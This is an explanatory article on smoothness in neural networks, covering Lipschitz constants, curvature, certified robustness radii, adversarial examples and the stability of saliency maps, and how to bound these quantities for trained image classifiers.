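# Smooth neural networks: making learned functions easier to interpret and harder to fool

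## What it means for a learned function to be smooth

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The network is smooth if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its outputs and, preferably, in its slopes. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training examples, but the function can still rise and fall sharply between them.

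A network that reacts strongly to tiny changes in its input is easy to fool, because an attacker can get a wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. It is also hard to explain, because many common explanations rely on its slopes, and a reader learns very little from slopes that differ wildly between two nearly identical images.

*A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" that covers anything from differentiability to robustness against perturbed inputs. Like most work on robustness and explanation, the paper considers only smoothness with respect to the inputs. Smoothness with respect to the weights, which affects how easily training converges, is a separate subject.

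### Scores, slopes and maps

The input x is a vector of d numbers, and f(x) is the network's score for one class. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of one output with respect to each input feature. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072, so the gradient has 3,072 entries. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, computes all of them in one backward pass. The loss, which is the error that training minimises, also has an input gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of all the network's outputs.

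The gradient is useful because it gives the best straight-line approximation near x. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to explain a network's output. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, so they used the gradient at one image as the weights of a linear approximation, valid only near that image. Their saliency map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

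An attacker can use the same numbers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. One of the simplest ways to make one, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope for that feature. If all 3,072 slopes have size 0.1 and every feature moves by 0.01, each feature alone shifts the output by 0.001, but together they shift it by about 3, which may well be enough to change the prediction.

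A network's gradient depends on which output is differentiated. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can change the gradient of each score. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses gradients of the loss, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used gradients of the raw scores. Two saliency maps of the same network can differ solely because one uses the loss and the other uses a raw score.

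### Distances and bounds

Whether something "changes little" depends on how we measure distance. The usual choices are the p-norms, which the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets out in full. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length, the infinity-norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The attack just described has size 0.01 in the infinity-norm, about 0.55 in the 2-norm and about 31 in the 1-norm. Slopes also depend on units. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every slope by 255 without changing any prediction. None of these norms tracks human perception very well, and Rosca and colleagues single out the 2-norm as a poor measure of distance between natural images.

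With a norm in hand, the Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. For a single differentiable output under the 2-norm, L equals the greatest length that the input gradient reaches anywhere. For several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian takes the place of that length. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It can be awkward to compute, and Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, notes that people sometimes constrain the Frobenius norm instead (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller. A network whose construction keeps L at or below 1 is a 1-Lipschitz network.

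When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combined function is at most the product of their individual constants. A network is a chain of such functions, so multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the whole network, though often a very loose one.

Curvature is how fast the input gradient changes. The second derivatives of one output form a matrix, the Hessian, with d rows and d columns, so it has more than nine million entries for the small photograph above. Its norm, usually the spectral norm, measures the curvature.

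### Three properties under one name

A mathematician may call a function smooth if it has derivatives of every order, while an engineer may mean that its slope has a modest upper limit or changes slowly. Even a function of one variable can have some of these properties and lack others. The table includes the ReLU and the softplus. The ReLU, the standard building block of many networks, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The softplus is a rounded ReLU with the formula (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), where β sets how sharp the bend is.

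| Function | Derivatives of every order? | Largest slope (absolute value) | Largest second derivative (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000x | yes | 1000 | 0 |
| ReLU | no, it has a kink at 0 | 1 | undefined at 0, and 0 elsewhere |
| Softplus with β = 10 | yes | just under 1 | 2.5 |
| x + 0.01 sin(1000x) | yes | 11 | 10,000 |

Differentiability alone is of little use as a measure of smoothness, because a derivative can exist everywhere and still be enormous. Rosca and colleagues object that differentiability is a very local property, and the table supports this. The last function is differentiable everywhere but has by far the worst curvature, while the ReLU is not differentiable everywhere but never has a slope above 1.

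If a function's slope is limited, so that no score can change faster than a known rate, a small change to the input cannot close a large margin and the prediction stays the same. Limiting how quickly the slope changes makes explanations stable, because a gradient computed at one image remains roughly right for its neighbours. A function can have stable explanations without stable predictions. The straight line 1000x has the same gradient everywhere, but changing x by 0.01 changes the output by 10. Srinivas and colleagues want their measure to identify such steep but nearly linear models. The Hessian norm alone does not do so reliably, because multiplying all the scores by ten also makes the Hessian ten times larger, so they divide the norm by the length of the gradient.

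In a ReLU network, each class score consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient jumps at every crease, but the Hessian is zero at almost every point, so a program that evaluates the Hessian at those points will find no curvature.

In real networks, small changes to the input tend to alter explanations before they alter predictions. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At noise levels between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, accuracy fell modestly, but the explanations of the noisy images correlated much less with those of the original images. Deliberately chosen changes do more damage than random noise. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) drastically changed the explanation map while holding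 the network's output constant, and traced the weakness to large curvature.

### A function that looks straight

The last row of the table repays a closer look. In f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) the ripple never exceeds 0.01, so on a graph of ordinary size the function is indistinguishable from the straight line f(x) = x. Its derivatives are

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x) and f″(x) = −10,000 sin(1000x).

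The slope runs from −9 to 11, and the second derivative reaches 10,000 in size.

The slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 half a ripple further on, at x ≈ 0.003, where the output has risen by only 0.003. An analyst would conclude from the first gradient that raising x increases the output steeply, and from the second that it decreases the output. The underlying trend has a slope of 1 at both points. The function's slope is negative at about 47% of all inputs, even though the function rises overall.

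The gradient is correct for steps much shorter than one ripple, but it isn't useful for longer ones. The analyst wanted the average slope, which is between 0.98 and 1.02 over any interval of length 1.

The Lipschitz constant of 11 misleads in the opposite direction. It allows the output to change by 11 when x changes by 1, but the actual change is never more than 1.02. Over much smaller steps the output can change faster. When x moves from 0 to 0.0016, the output changes by more than seven times as much as x does. A global constant reflects the function's steepest point at the smallest scale, even when neither that point nor that scale matters.

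Something similar happens in image classifiers. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in a straight line between two images that look the same to people, and tracked the slopes of the class score with respect to one pixel's colour values. The slopes swung sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient, although the model classified every image along the way correctly. The researchers conjectured that such swings cause much of the speckle in saliency maps, but allowed that the scattered pixels might really affect the network's decision. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also describe the speckle, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same erratic gradients as its reason for averaging maps over noisy copies of an image.

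### One cause for two faults

The idea of training networks to be smooth is older than concerns about how to interpret them or how easily they are fooled. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training error, to keep small changes to an input from changing the outputs. They wanted better accuracy on unseen data, and reported significant gains across different architectures and test sets. The method is called double backpropagation because it requires the derivative of a derivative. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) still credits them for it.

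The security problem dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of an image classifier. These bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which bounds the whole network, is about 790,000. That allows an input change of length 0.001 to move the scores by up to 790. A small enough bound would have ruled out damaging inputs, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

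Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, connected the two complaints. Explanations and many attacks both use the input gradient. They argued that if the raw gradient is so noisy that people must smooth it before looking at it, the noise may come from a fault in the model, and smoothing may hide pixels to which the model is sensitive. They hypothesized that a model trained to have smooth input gradients, with fewer extreme values, would be both easier to interpret and harder to fool.

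The sine example shows why this is plausible. A ripple of height a and frequency w can add as much as aw to the slope and aw² to the curvature, so flattening the ripple reduces both.

Ross and Doshi-Velez's evidence was encouraging but limited. On three small image datasets, networks trained with a gradient penalty were harder to fool with adversarial examples made for other networks, but seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on the penalised networks themselves. In a pilot study, 11 people read 16.4% of the penalised network's altered handwritten digits as the attacker's target, against 2.0% for an ordinary network, so the successful attacks on the penalised network more often really turned one digit into another. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the gradient maps looked more sensible, but said they could make no quantitative claim.

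Srinivas and colleagues later questioned the mechanism. They point out that unstable gradients come mainly from large Hessians, so the penalty on slope probably reduced curvature by accident. If that is right, the hypothesis holds only in a weaker form, in which one change to training can improve both predictions and explanations but may not. A network could also have slopes small enough to pass a test and still be too sharply curved.

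### The order of work

For that reason, a project of this kind should begin with a numerical goal that specifies a norm. The goal might be that no input change smaller than 0.5 in the 2-norm flips a prediction, or that the gradient maps of near-identical images correlate above 0.9. The next step is to measure the existing network, which occasionally meets the goal already.

It makes sense to choose a method only after that. The options are a penalty during training, layers that cannot exceed a given slope, and averaging over noise. Each has a strength to set, and setting it too high pushes the network towards a constant function, which is perfectly smooth but useless. Among the penalty strengths that left the network at least 97% as accurate on ordinary validation images, Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the one that best resisted attacks transferred from other models. The final step is to test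 whether the network meets the stated goal on images and attacks that were not used for tuning.

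## What smoothness guarantees about predictions and explanations

Limiting a network's slope keeps its predictions stable when the input changes slightly, and limiting its curvature does the same for its gradient maps. In both cases, a short calculation gives a distance from the original input within which the guarantee holds.

### A safe distance around each input

Suppose a network's vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm, and the network predicts class y with margin M. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The prediction can change only if this movement brings another class's score level with y's.

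Let a be the drop in the score of class y and b the rise in the rival's score. Both are components of the same movement, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The rival gains a + b on class y. Under that constraint, a + b is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. Every rival starts at least M behind, so none of them can catch up as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which provably no change to the input can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave an early version of this argument. It applies to the raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Once L is known, finding the radius takes almost no computation, because the network produces the margin whenever it makes a prediction.

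With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.71 if L = 1 and 0.014 if L = 50. The usual benchmark radius for small colour photographs is 36/255, or about 0.14. The network with L = 1 passes comfortably, but the one with L = 50 falls short by a factor of ten and would need a margin of about 10 to pass. The benchmark change is small by human standards. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it would move each value by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

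A large margin alone is not evidence of safety, because multiplying every score by ten makes both M and L ten times larger and leaves the radius unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in slope limits, illustrates this with one CIFAR-10 photograph. A ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but a change of length about 0.07 can overturn its prediction. The tutorial's 1-Lipschitz model has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The difference in robustness may be even larger than these distances suggest, because the ResNet's prediction actually changes at 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz model may withstand changes longer than 0.24.

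The factor of √2 is specific to the 2-norm. Brau and colleagues state the result for every p-norm, and the same reasoning gives the other common cases. If the infinity-norm measures both inputs and scores, each of the two scores can move by L‖δ‖, so the denominator becomes 2L. In the 1-norm, the changes in the two scores add up to at most L‖δ‖, so the denominator is L. A radius can be much smaller when converted to another norm. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a Euclidean radius of 0.71 rules out an attack that changes every colour value only if each value moves by less than about 0.013.

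A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at the moment of prediction. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. A network that gives every image the same scores, with one class scoring highest, has an unlimited certified radius on every image, but its certified robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

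### How cautious the certificate is

A small certified radius may reflect a weak proof rather than a fragile prediction. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. This bound can be loose because the value used for L exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the steepest slope lies far from the image, or because the steepest slope near the image does not continue all the way to the boundary.

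Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated each of these losses for a small image classifier, and the crude bound on L accounted for nearly all of the total. In the ordinarily trained version, their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each image instead would have increased the radius by a further factor of only 1.13, and the shortest successful attack they found was 1.82 times the resulting radius. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median successful attack had a length of 0.97.

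They then trained the same network to have large margins relative to its bound on L, a method covered in a later section. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Half of the new network's predictions were therefore provably safe at a distance where attacks had typically succeeded against the old one. So the formula can give useful radii, but mostly for networks trained with it in mind. If a program underestimates L, it will also overstate the radius.

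### The same output with a different explanation

None of these guarantees protects explanations. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski's team could change an explanation map to almost any other map without changing the output. In one example, the new map was a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. In another, a picture of a dog was given the explanation map of a picture of a cat.

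Their method uses gradient descent on the pixels to find a new image that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference between the image's current explanation map and the target map. The second is the squared change in the network's outputs, multiplied by a weight that sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. Adjusting the explanation map this way requires the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The team therefore replaced each ReLU with a softplus during the search, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

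Researchers attacked VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, using 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. The manipulated images looked very similar to the originals, but their explanation maps closely resembled the target maps. Every image kept its original classification, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Attacks on three other architectures gave comparable results.

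A prediction certificate could not have ruled out this attack, because the predictions did not change. Such an attacker looks for a nearby image with the same output but a different gradient. Whether one exists depends on the shape of the set of inputs that share an output.

### The curvature theorem

A contour line on a hillside joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Along a straight contour, the uphill direction never changes. Where the contour bends, the uphill direction turns with it, and a tighter bend turns it faster. Walking a distance s along a circular contour of radius r turns the uphill direction by an angle of s/r. The turn per unit distance, 1/r, is the circle's curvature.

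The theorem in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* extends this to networks. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class. The inputs with g(x) = c form a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and the gradient ∇g is perpendicular to it at every point. The theorem concerns the gradient's direction, n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖. This rescaling keeps the relative importance of the pixels the same. An attacker who keeps the output constant must stay on the surface, so the surface's curvature limits how fast n can change.

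A surface in many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, and geometers call these amounts its principal curvatures. Write λ for the largest of them in absolute value. For a network with softplus activations, the theorem states that two nearby points p and q on the surface satisfy

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · D(p, q) ≤ βC · D(p, q),

where D(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus, and C depends on the network.

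The proof first bounds the Hessian. A softplus has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most β/4, so applying the chain rule twice through all the layers bounds the size of the Hessian by β times a number that depends only on the weights. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. If that length never falls below some value c, then λ is at most βC, where C is the weight-dependent number divided by c. The gradient's direction turns at a rate of at most λ along the shortest path from p to q, so its total change is at most λ times the path's length.

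Lowering β therefore lowers the bound in proportion. Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows without limit, so a ReLU network has no such bound. This is a reason to use a softplus with a small β when computing explanations, even if the network uses ReLUs to predict.

The theorem is more useful for identifying what to reduce than for calculating a bound to rely on. The weight-dependent part multiplies the norms of all the layers together, counting many of them twice. For ten layers with a norm of 3 each, it comes to about five billion. The bound also weakens wherever the gradient is very small. The theorem uses distance along the surface, which can be much greater than the straight-line distance between two points, so two images with almost identical pixels may still be far apart.

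Later experiments fit the theorem's account of the cause. Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with weight decay (which keeps the weights small), softplus activations instead of ReLUs, and a penalty on the Hessian. Each method reduces a quantity in the proof, and together they made explanations clearly more resilient to random changes in the input.

### One neuron, worked through

The effect of β is easiest to see in a network with one neuron, f(x) = softplus(w·x). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) does the calculation for a general activation function, of which the softplus is a special case.

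Write s = w·x. The gradient of f is σ(βs)w, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, an exact value that Luo and colleagues prove in order to correct a looser figure of 1 in the literature. So the factor σ(βs) changes by at most β/4 for each unit of change in s. When the input moves from x to x′, s changes by at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖. Multiplying these together, and then by the length of w, gives

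‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (β‖w‖²/4) ‖x′ − x‖.

The table shows this for a weight vector w of length 2. The last column shows how much the gradient changes when the input moves 0.01 along w, across the middle of the bend.

| β | Lipschitz constant of f | Fastest rate of change of the gradient | Change in the gradient over a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

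The Lipschitz constant is the same in every row, so it doesn't show that the three neurons differ in smoothness. With β = 1, the step barely changes the gradient, while with β = 1,000, the step increases the gradient's length from almost zero to its full value.

A single neuron's gradient always points along its weight vector w, so only the gradient's length can change, and the neuron's surfaces of constant output are flat. The gradient can change direction only with at least two neurons whose weight vectors point in different directions. In softplus(x₁) + softplus(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two input features, the gradient is close to (1, 0) where only the first neuron is active and close to (1, 1) where both are. The gradient therefore turns by about 45 degrees as the second neuron becomes active, and a sharper softplus makes it turn over a shorter distance.

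### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

A Lipschitz constant L limits the length of the gradient to at most L. The gradients at two inputs can still point in opposite directions and differ by as much as 2L, however close the inputs are. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is −1 just to the left of zero and +1 just to the right.

The same thing can happen while the output stays constant. Let f(x) be the distance from x to a fixed point in the plane, so that its graph is a cone. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the tip, so L = 1, and its contours are circles. At a distance of 0.01 from the tip, moving 0.016 along the contour turns the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the output. This is a small version of the attack on VGG-16, and it works even though the predictions of f are about as easy to certify as any function's could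 be.

Gradients are stable only if they satisfy a Lipschitz condition of their own. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation method robust near x, with constant λ, if the explanation changes by at most λ times the change in the input throughout a neighbourhood of x. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists a global version of this condition among the properties an explanation should have, and notes that raw gradient maps do not satisfy it in practice.

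Wang and colleagues give two bounds on λ for gradient maps. The first is proportional to the model's Lipschitz constant. It can't hold in general for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the creases and no fixed rate of change can bound a jump. The second bound is more useful: within a radius r, the gradient changes by at most about r times the Hessian's spectral norm (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value).

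That second bound leads to a rough counterpart of the margin certificate. Suppose that the gradient at an image has length G and that the Hessian's spectral norm is at most K everywhere within a distance r. The gradient at any point in that neighbourhood lies within Kr of the original, so it can turn by an angle whose sine is at most Kr/G. To keep the cosine similarity between the two maps above 0.9 (cosine similarity is a close relative of correlation, and equals 1 for maps that point the same way), it is enough that

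r < 0.44 G/K.

The ratio K/G is essentially the normalised curvature that Srinivas and colleagues proposed. A smaller slope enlarges the safe distance for predictions, but a smaller G with the same K shrinks the safe distance for explanations. A method that reduces a network's slope without also reducing its curvature can therefore make the direction of its gradients less stable.

### Where curvature matters for predictions too

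A true Lipschitz constant bounds the slope at every input, so the prediction certificate doesn't depend on curvature. In practice, people often know only the slope at the image itself, and curvature then determines how far from the image that slope stays approximately correct.

Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by 1 and the gradient of this lead has length 1. If the function were linear, the input would have to move a distance of 1 to overturn the prediction. If the curvature can be as high as 100, the lead can fall by r + 50r² over a distance r, and moving the input by 0.13 may be enough. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound of this form and connect it to gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its slopes are small at the data points, even though they grow quickly a short distance away.

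Low curvature can thus help protect predictions, but it is not enough on its own. The line 1000x has no curvature, yet a small change in x changes its value a thousand times as much. Wang and colleagues argue that better explanations can bring better predictions, using a penalty on the largest gradient near each training image. This penalty limits how much nearby gradients can differ, which keeps explanations stable, and it also limits how far an attacker can raise the loss. Because both benefits come from limiting the slope, explanations made stable in some other way need not come with safer predictions.

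They also describe how making predictions provably robust can stabilize explanations. One method pushes the creases of a ReLU network away from the training images, which enlarges the region around each image where the explanation cannot change. This stability comes from the size of the flat pieces, not from a low Lipschitz constant.

### What trained networks show

Srinivas and colleagues trained networks that separate the two kinds of smoothness fairly well. All were versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their accuracies on unaltered images were almost identical, at about 77%. The table gives averages over test images, with slope and curvature measured on the loss.

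| Training method | Length of the gradient | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Penalty on curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Penalty on slope | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% |

In the second row, the curvature penalty cut normalised curvature to about a quarter but slightly lengthened the gradient, and accuracy under attack rose by only two percentage points. Reducing the slope raised that accuracy by more than twenty points. However, the low-curvature networks' gradients were up to ten times steadier under random noise than the standard network's, relative to their length.

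The slope penalty is a less clean test because it also reduced curvature to a third. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that this happens because one part of the loss's Hessian consists of products of the scores' gradients, so shortening the gradients also shrinks that part.

With these averages, the rule r < 0.44 G/K implies that gradient maps should stay well aligned over a distance of about 0.0016 for the standard network and about 0.017 for the network with both penalties. The guaranteed distances would be shorter, because the rule requires the highest curvature near each image rather than the average. Even 0.017 is only about an eighth of the benchmark radius for predictions, so a network can be smooth enough to pass a demanding test of its predictions and still offer very little assurance about its explanations.

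Bhusal and colleagues found a milder version of the same split in adversarial training, which teaches a network on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%, and random noise in the images changed the gradient maps less. But a measure that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the output worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. The same measure also worsened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures (from 11.03 to 13.12), and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet (from 2.74 to 2.88).

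They conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the outputs barely move. The evidence for this is weaker than the result on VGG-16. Two of the three differences are small, and the measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output. Adversarial training makes outputs move less, so the ratio can rise even if the explanations have not become less steady.

### Explanations that do not use the gradient

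Curvature matters here because a gradient map consists of slopes. An explanation that consists of outputs needs only a limit on the slope. Occlusion is a common example. It scores each feature by the drop in the output when that feature is removed:

φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without feature i).

If the input moves by δ, each of the two outputs on the right changes by at most L‖δ‖, so the score of any one feature changes by at most 2L‖δ‖. The full list of d scores therefore moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 2√d L‖δ‖. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) contains a similar result for methods that remove one feature at a time, including a version in which the Lipschitz condition holds only with high probability.

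*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) extends the idea to a much wider family of methods. The explanation's rate of change is at most the product of two factors, one for how the method removes features and one for how it summarises the results. If the method replaces a removed feature with a fixed value, or with values drawn independently of the rest of the input, the first factor is L. If the replacement depends on the remaining features, the first factor is larger, because changing the input also changes the replacement.

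Someone who can control only the Lipschitz constant therefore has a good reason to prefer occlusion to gradient maps. But the guaranteed limit on how far a score can move may still be large compared with the score itself. With L = 1 and an input change of length 0.01, each feature's score may move by up to 0.02, and removing a single pixel from a photograph may well change the output by less than that. Removing whole patches has larger effects, so the same limit is more useful there.

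Attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each part of its input, follow neither pattern. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that the stability of standard attention maps depends on how evenly a layer can be forced to spread its attention, and that methods that stabilize gradients often fail to stabilize these maps.

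Most of the evidence that training can make explanations more stable is empirical. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) criticises the penalties that researchers have used to stabilise gradient maps because they may help on the inputs tested but offer no guarantees. It instead certifies the explanation itself by averaging over noisy copies of the input, so that no change within a stated Euclidean distance can alter the certified map.

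## Measuring how smooth a trained network is

The guarantees for predictions require the Lipschitz constant L, and those for explanations require a limit K on the curvature near an input. Neither is easy to compute for a trained network, even when every weight is known. In a ReLU network each neuron is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives the network a different linear map. L is the largest spectral norm among the maps whose patterns occur for some input. Part of the difficulty is working out which patterns occur, since a network with only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable ones.

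Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all networks would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several exact methods, all of which take exponential time. In practice, people compute lower and upper bounds on L instead.

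### Sampling slopes gives a lower bound

The spectral norm of the Jacobian at an input is the network's steepest slope there, so L is at least that large. The largest value over many inputs is therefore a lower bound on L.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, checked how far this falls short. They trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a square until it classified all of them correctly. The steepest slope at the training points was 135.8. Checking a million points spread densely over the whole square raised this maximum only to 144.2, while the simplest upper bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near its decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it.

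The space of photographs is too large to sample densely, so for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at a million blends of them. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. Adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 raised the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant only marginally. These results are good evidence about inputs that resemble the data but not about the rest of the space, and sampling can always miss a narrow region where the function is steep.

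The computation required depends on the number of outputs. An ImageNet Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for each of the 1.2 million training images takes almost as much computation as training a ResNet-50. Khromov and Singh used a subset of 200,000 images. Luo and colleagues also search for inputs where the network is steeper, using an ordinary optimiser to increase the length of the gradient. This search requires replacing a ReLU network's activations with softplus, as the attack on explanation maps did.

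### Multiplying layers gives an upper bound

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, if no activation has a slope above 1. The usual way to estimate the spectral norm of a weight matrix W is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v closer to the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wv after the last round estimates the spectral norm.

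Stopping the iteration early underestimates the spectral norm, which is the most that W can stretch any vector, because v has not yet converged to the vector that W stretches most. The error can be large when W stretches many directions by similar amounts.

Gram iteration approaches the same number, the spectral norm of W, from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this on the result. After k rounds, each singular value σ has become σ to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm of the final matrix is at least its largest singular value, so the 2ᵏ-th root of that norm is at least the spectral norm of W. Each squaring makes the largest singular value bigger relative to the smaller ones, so this upper bound converges to the spectral norm as k grows.

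The table compares the two for a matrix with one singular value of 3 and 999 singular values of 2. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components along all 1,000 singular directions.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 63.3 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 3.0002 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3.0000 |

After three rounds, power iteration's estimate is still close to 2. If a program stopped there for a network with ten such layers, the product would be about 29 times too small and every certified radius about 29 times too large. A program can safely stop Gram iteration at any round, but each round multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, and the program has to rescale them to keep the numbers from overflowing.

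Other kinds of layer need some care. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, and a common shortcut is to flatten the grid into a matrix and take that matrix's spectral norm. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses this shortcut for a collection of ResNet-18 models but warns that the result is not guaranteed to bound the layer's norm. Power iteration can work on the convolution itself, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) mentions Gram iteration as another option for convolutional layers. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor once training is over, so its norm is the largest factor. Where a skip connection adds a block's input to its output, the bounds for the two paths add.

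### Why the product is loose

Suppose one layer multiplies by diag(3, 0.1), which triples the first feature and divides the second by ten, and the next multiplies by diag(0.1, 3). Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 9. But the second layer shrinks the feature that the first one stretched, and together they multiply both features by 0.3. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.3, with or without a ReLU in between, and the bound is 30 times too large after two layers. Ten such pairs would have a bound of about 3.5 billion and a true constant of about 0.000006.

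This example is easy to fix by rescaling the weights. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. With c = 10 for the second neuron, the layers become diag(1, 1) and diag(0.3, 0.3), and the product is exactly 0.3.

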